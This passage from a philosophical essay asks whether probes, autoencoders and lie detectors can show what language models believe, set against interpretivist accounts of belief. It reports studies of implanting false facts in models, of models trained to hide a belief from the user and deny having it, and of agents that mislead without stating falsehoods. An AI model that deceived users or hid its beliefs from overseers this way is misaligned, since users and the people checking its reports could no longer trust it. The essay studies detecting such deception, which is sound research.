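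Davidson's interpreter would set the probe aside and look at what else the agent says and does. If the agent keeps recommending Tuesday and warns the next user about Monday closures, the best interpretation is that it believes the museum is closed on Mondays and told the first user something else. If everything else it does fits a museum that opens on Mondays, the best interpretation is that it believes the museum is open. Dennett would probably reach the same verdicts by asking which belief predicts more of the agent's behaviour. Schwitzgebel would call the agent an in-between case if some of its dispositions fitted each belief. Representationalists would care most about the internal state, but they would need to know that it functions as a belief, which a probe's output doesn't show. Lewis's interpreter may use all the physical facts, so would weigh the probe's reading against the other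 evidence.

How much weight to give a probe's reading of a model's internal states depends on why it differs from what the model says. The model may be lying or playing a character, or it may have no settled view. The probe may also have learned to detect something other than truth. This happened often enough in early research that it is worth checking first.

### How researchers read internal states

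A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Researchers usually take $h$ from the end of a statement, because in these models the activations for a word can't reflect the words after it. They run thousands of labelled statements through the model and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the probe sorts them well. The probe receives only the activations, not the statements themselves, so if it also does well on new statements, the activations carry information that separates the true ones from the false ones.

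The Othello network shows why this isn't enough. Kenneth Li's probes recovered the board almost perfectly, but only an intervention on the activations showed that the network used this information. The choice of labels matters too. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that labelling the squares by colour gives very different results from labelling them by whose turn it is. This makes sense, because "mine" and "yours" are more useful than "black" and "white" for predicting both players' moves.

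Some methods start from interventions, as in an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues that Chalmers describes. They gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the answer changed, then restored the original activations bit by bit to see which ones brought back "Paris". Activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those just before the output. After the researchers edited that layer to make the model answer "Rome", it also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. This looks like a change of belief, except that the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as someone who believed the tower was in Rome presumably would.

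These methods find only what researchers already have in mind, but a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidates. Researchers train this second network to reproduce a model's activations after passing them through a middle layer in which almost every unit must stay at zero. In Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million of these units, with only about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and sometimes to other bridges. When the researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. Just under half of the units seemed to have a clear meaning, though Claude itself interpreted them.

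Most of these units correspond to concepts, and a list of active concepts doesn't show which proposition the model is representing. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on this by training one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name went with which country. They could then tell, for example, that the model represented Greg as living in Italy. Newer tools, including Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, turn activations into ordinary sentences, but researchers still have to check whether those sentences are accurate.

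### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, built similar probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on subjects missing from the training data. On scientific facts the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. When they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on the positive version of every test statement and on 550 negated statements about companies, but these reached only 53% to 60%.

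Whatever the probes had found, it wasn't truth. In *Truth is Universal*, Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation and a better classifier. According to Friedman and Duede, they concluded that models track truth along two directions in the activations. A general direction, $t_G$, works for all statements, while another, $t_P$, reverses when a statement is negated. Roughly speaking, being true shifts the activations by $t_G + t_P$ for a positive statement and by $t_G - t_P$ for a negated one. A probe trained only on positive statements may learn the sum of the two as its $w$. For a true negated statement, the shift then changes the probe's total by

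$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, this is negative, and the probe leans towards classifying the true statement as false. That would explain how a probe could do worse than chance. The new classifier correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies.

Many probes still fail when a model is role-playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as characters who reject plain facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and people reviewed the resulting 8,916 answers. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. If a probe classifies "The earth is flat" as true while the model is playing a flat-earther, the probe may be tracking what the character would accept. An interpreter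 who ascribes beliefs to personas might even say that the probe correctly identified the character's belief but misidentified the assistant's.

### Four standards for a belief representation

Because of failures like these, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal state should meet before anyone treats it as a belief. A state can meet each standard to varying degrees.

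- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, what researchers decode from the state is mostly true.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent, extend to sentences built with "and" and "not", and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model uses the state as a belief when it works out what to write.

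Requiring an internal state to be accurate and coherent applies Davidson's principle of charity to it, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. Like Davidson's interpreter, they start with obvious matters, and they wouldn't test accuracy on monetary policy or free will. But on settled questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, so a probe could detect one of those instead and still look accurate. Requiring coherence doesn't rule this out, because the sentences that are true in a well-written detective story are also consistent with one another.

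Testing whether a model uses a belief requires intervening on its internal states. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was relying on the belief about umbrellas. But Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a general test is hard to design, because what a system does with a belief depends on what it wants. An honest agent would use a true belief about a museum's opening hours to inform the user, while a dishonest one could use the same belief to mislead them. Researchers who look inside a model therefore have to work out its beliefs and desires together, as Ramsey and Davidson had to from the outside.

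Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement has no equivalent in Davidson. They include it mainly for practical reasons, since a probe that works only for cities can't be used to find out what a model thinks about job candidates. They concede that a model might track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense. Interpretivists have no reason to count piecemeal tracking against a model that behaves coherently.

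The two philosophers also justified looking inside models by pointing out that models in 2024 did very little. The models didn't make long-term plans, and offering them money for accurate forecasts was pointless. That argument is weaker now that agents work on a task for hours and Smolin and Wilder have recovered stable degrees of belief from models' decisions. Friedman and Duede report some evidence that large models have internal states that meet the standards of accuracy and uniformity. The evidence that models use these states is less clear, and researchers haven't agreed on whether the states amount to beliefs.

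### Implanted facts

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and see how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, ranging from plausible news to the wild claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared a persuasive prompt, direct edits to particular weights, and further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the false fact for granted.

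They then measured what they call belief depth. They took a model trained on the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, and tested whether the claim affected its answers on other topics by asking it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. To test whether the claim survived pressure, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false, or had another model argue with it for four turns. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the claim in the same way as its genuine knowledge.

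Direct edits mostly failed. Models that had only read a persuasive prompt used the false fact in their work, but they often abandoned it under pressure, and their activations still represented it as false. Their words and internal states disagreed, but an interpreter who kept arguing with them would have discovered this without a probe. The models trained on documents usually kept the fact, defended it and represented it much as they represented genuine knowledge, except when it contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

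The model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Neither "it believes the law" nor "it doesn't" predicts both responses. Schwitzgebel's in-between category fits this case well. An interpreter could also ascribe different beliefs to the model in different settings, as we might with someone who is superstitious only at the card table.

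Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single small model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag. On simple questions about facts the model had not seen in training, the share of answers showing belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. By "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believes, so the rate measures quasi-belief.

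They also looked inside the model, using a technique similar to the one in Anthropic's soccer experiment. It measures how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appear in the middle layers while a model answers. These words appeared clearly in the original model when the tag contained a falsehood. In the trained model, they were about as faint for false facts as for true ones. The internal evidence therefore matched the behaviour, although the trained model still backed down more easily when users challenged it than models trained on documents about a single fact.

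Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. They warn that this makes their test less trustworthy, because the model has practised what the test measures. Anyone interpreting a machine should share this worry. An applicant who has memorised answers to an interviewer's usual questions may not know the subject, so the interviewer needs new ones. An interpretivist can accept this, because being interpretable as a believer means behaving like one in situations the system has not practised.

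Implanting one belief in a model can also disturb its other beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including real entities, famous fictions such as Hogwarts, and names the researchers had made up. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the model that took its facts from the tag kept most of it. Davidson's holism would lead us to expect some damage of this kind, because a firmly held falsehood has to fit with the believer's other beliefs.

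### Lying and being wrong

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish a liar from someone who is mistaken by whether the speaker believes the statement is false. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, it is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training might instead have made it believe that the sky is green, or given it a reflex with no belief behind it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide things. They found only limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said, so earlier tests of lie detectors may have used examples mislabelled as lies.

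They therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked for the hidden beliefs. One secretly takes the user to be a woman. When a user asks it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it replies that it has no information, although it writes in its chain of thought that it knows and should deny knowing. On unfamiliar tasks, the versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time.

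Davidson's interpreter could work out what the model believes without a probe. The French ending and the denial fit together if the model believes the user is a woman and wants to hide this, but not if it has no view about the user. This interpretation also predicts what the model will do when a user asks for a birthday poem in Spanish.

Cooney and colleagues tested several lie detectors on models they had instructed to lie and on the 13 models they had trained to lie. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. It is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers identified as honest.

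| Detector | What it uses | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another detector, which used GPT-5.5 Pro to read the chain of thought as well as the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained models. The comparison somewhat favors this detector, because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought. Across 31 models instructed to lie, all the detectors worked better on more capable models. This is encouraging, but developers most need to catch models that learned to deceive in training. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors can contribute to an audit but can't support confident claims about what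 a model believes.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) showed that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false. If the ticketing agent wanted to sell Monday tickets, it could truthfully say that many museums open on Mondays, and it may well believe this. To recognise the deception, an interpreter has to work out what the agent wants the user to conclude.

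### Asking the model

Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that asking a model what it believes would help, though it would be simpler, because the model can respond with the kind of answer its training favours without drawing on any internal record of its beliefs.

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, goes further and denies that models' reports about themselves are introspection at all. She argues against a "lightweight" account, on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, who defend a version of this account, had a model estimate its temperature setting. Zakharova replies that the model may have inferred the setting from the text it had written. Anyone could do the same with another system's text, so the model could be right about the setting and wrong about whose it is. Someone who introspects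 can't make that mistake, because if I am aware of feeling doubtful, I can't be wondering whether the doubt is someone else's.

Zakharova's objection to the temperature test is convincing, but it doesn't apply to every report. In Anthropic's soccer experiment, nothing in the text could have led Claude to say rugby, so at least some reports depend on the internal states they describe. She also argues that a model has no lasting subject to do the introspecting, and that the lightweight account would count too many merely self-regulating systems as introspective. Both points bear more on whether a model has self-knowledge than on whether its reports are good evidence, since a petrol gauge can be reliable without self-knowledge.

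In the museum case, self-reports have a more ordinary limitation. An agent that lies about the opening hours can also lie about what it believes. Even an honest agent will usually give the same answer to "Do you believe the museum is open on Mondays?" and "Is the museum open on Mondays?", so also asking about its belief tells the user very little.

### Chalmers's thought log

If researchers could list everything a system believed and wanted, they could look up whether it had lied. Chalmers proposes making such lists as a long-term goal, which he calls "thought logging". The logging system would use facts about a model's algorithm, and perhaps its environment, to record its attitudes as they changed. In his example, the log of a chess program shows the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A more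 ambitious log would also record which attitudes were reasons for others.

One obstacle he identifies is that researchers who train a probe for a proposition need to know when it is true, which is much easier on an Othello board than in ordinary life. Another difficulty is that the training labels record what is true, while a log of the model's beliefs should record what the model believes. These match when the model is right, so the method works best in the cases where researchers have least to learn from it.

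The log would also have to be open-ended. A standard probe finds only the proposition that researchers trained it to find, but the most important entry might be one that nobody thought of. No log could include every belief, since a system that believes the museum is closed arguably also believes endlessly many things that follow from it, such as that the museum is closed or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments, or letting researchers search the log for particular attitudes. Autoencoders are better at finding unexpected items, but they mostly find concepts rather than propositions.

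Finally, the log must record which attitude the agent has, for example whether it predicts that the user will buy Monday tickets or has that as a goal. Truth probes apply at best to states that resemble belief, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals without independent information about what the goals are. A chain of thought is written in sentences and often contains explicit goals and probabilities, but it may be incomplete or unfaithful.

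Davidson would add that activations alone can't show what an attitude is about. Chalmers answers that the logging system could either take in facts about the environment or describe attitudes in a way that doesn't depend on those facts, for example by writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". The second option may be enough to catch a dishonest ticketing agent, but it wouldn't satisfy Davidson, who would ask what makes anything inside the agent about a liquid.

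### Can internal evidence overrule behaviour?

Every method so far has relied on someone's interpretation of what models say and do. To train a truth probe, researchers label English sentences as true or false. They apply the principle of charity by assuming that the model takes the sentences to mean what English speakers mean by them and gets most of them right. Lie detectors depend on behaviour even more openly. In the dataset behind one case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. Its correct answers elsewhere are the evidence that it believed otherwise.

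Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that testing a lie detector is circular, because researchers need a model that certainly believes the opposite of what it says, but showing this already requires a way to detect lies. Researchers can only build test models whose hidden beliefs show up somewhere in their output, for instance in a chain of thought or the form of a French participle. Beliefs that never show up in a model's output can't be part of the test, so nobody knows how well any detector would do on them.

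Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods therefore need much more careful study of behaviour. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides what she says, has to be fairly consistent and can concern any subject, so it might pass many tests for belief. We tell the two apart by changing the situation. If she needs a babysitter and won't hire the client, she probably doesn't believe he is innocent. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too crude to draw this distinction, and that researchers should vary the conversation, the tools and the stakes to see what changes.

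They also borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had been studying the fish by applying signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunting, they realised that such signals mostly resemble communication from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. They discovered a filtering mechanism only after they tried narrow signals. Likewise, someone looking for beliefs inside a model needs to know what the model does with them.

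Cappelen and Dever are more pessimistic. They argue that finding a mental state with these methods is neither necessary nor sufficient for the state to be there. To show it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a "Chomsky module" with all the rules of grammar. The speaker usually produces sentences with quick shortcuts, which the module only occasionally checks and corrects. Anyone who examined the brain during a conversation would find the shortcuts and miss the rules, yet in their view the speaker is following the rules. They add that a helpful linguist or a community's habits of correction could do the module's job from outside the speaker's head. Similarly, a model might be reasoning by the rules of logic even if no researcher can find those rules at work in its activations.

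Cappelen and Dever use the example of a unit in an image classifier to argue that detection isn't sufficient. Researchers work out which image activates the unit most, see a dog's snout in it, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the image is only a pattern of pixels until someone interprets it, and that it was the researchers who interpreted it as a snout. Similarly, if a patch of neurons shaped like Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, its shape wouldn't mean you were thinking about Argentina.

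The snout argument is strong against methods that only look for what activates a unit, but weaker against interventions. If amplifying the unit makes the network call cats dogs, and suppressing it makes the network miss dogs whose snouts are in view but not dogs seen from behind, then the label "snout" describes the unit's effect on the network's outputs as well as what activates it. The researchers still have to interpret those outputs, but an interpreter of people has to do that too. The Chomsky module shows that examining a system only while it is working can leave out what matters. Chalmers already includes a system's history among the facts that an interpreter may use, so he could count the training that shaped the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that internal findings, combined with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about thought. Friedman and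 Duede, who share many of their doubts, still expect these methods to produce important results as part of a larger programme.

The circularity isn't vicious either. The first people to make thermometers could check them only against what felt hot or cold. Thermometers later proved so consistent, with one another and with events like the boiling of water, that people began to trust them over their own sensations. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but we now say that its temperature hardly changes. We could come to trust a truth probe in the same way, but it would have to agree with behaviour in clear cases, work on subjects and in situations far from its training data, and correctly predict what models do later when their words are misleading. The probes of 2026 don't yet meet this standard, since many of them fail when a model plays a character or has learned to deceive.

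Even a much better probe couldn't overrule everything else the agent says and does. Suppose the agent says that the museum is open on Mondays, books Monday visits for its users, and is ready to defend the claim with evidence. If the probe still classifies the claim as false, an interpretivist will conclude that the probe is faulty, as we would with a thermometer that read below freezing in boiling water. A representationalist can insist that the agent might secretly believe the museum is closed, but representationalism counts a state as a belief partly because of what it does, and the supposed secret belief apparently has no effect on what the agent says or does.

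It is harder to decide what to ascribe when the agent's behaviour is mixed or there is little of it. For example, it might have told a user that the museum is open on Mondays but suggested Tuesday without giving a reason. Researchers could suppress the state that the probe detects and rerun the conversation. If the agent now offers Monday tickets, an interpreter has good reason to ascribe the belief that the museum is closed on Mondays. If nothing changes, the interpreter should give the probe little weight and keep asking the agent questions.
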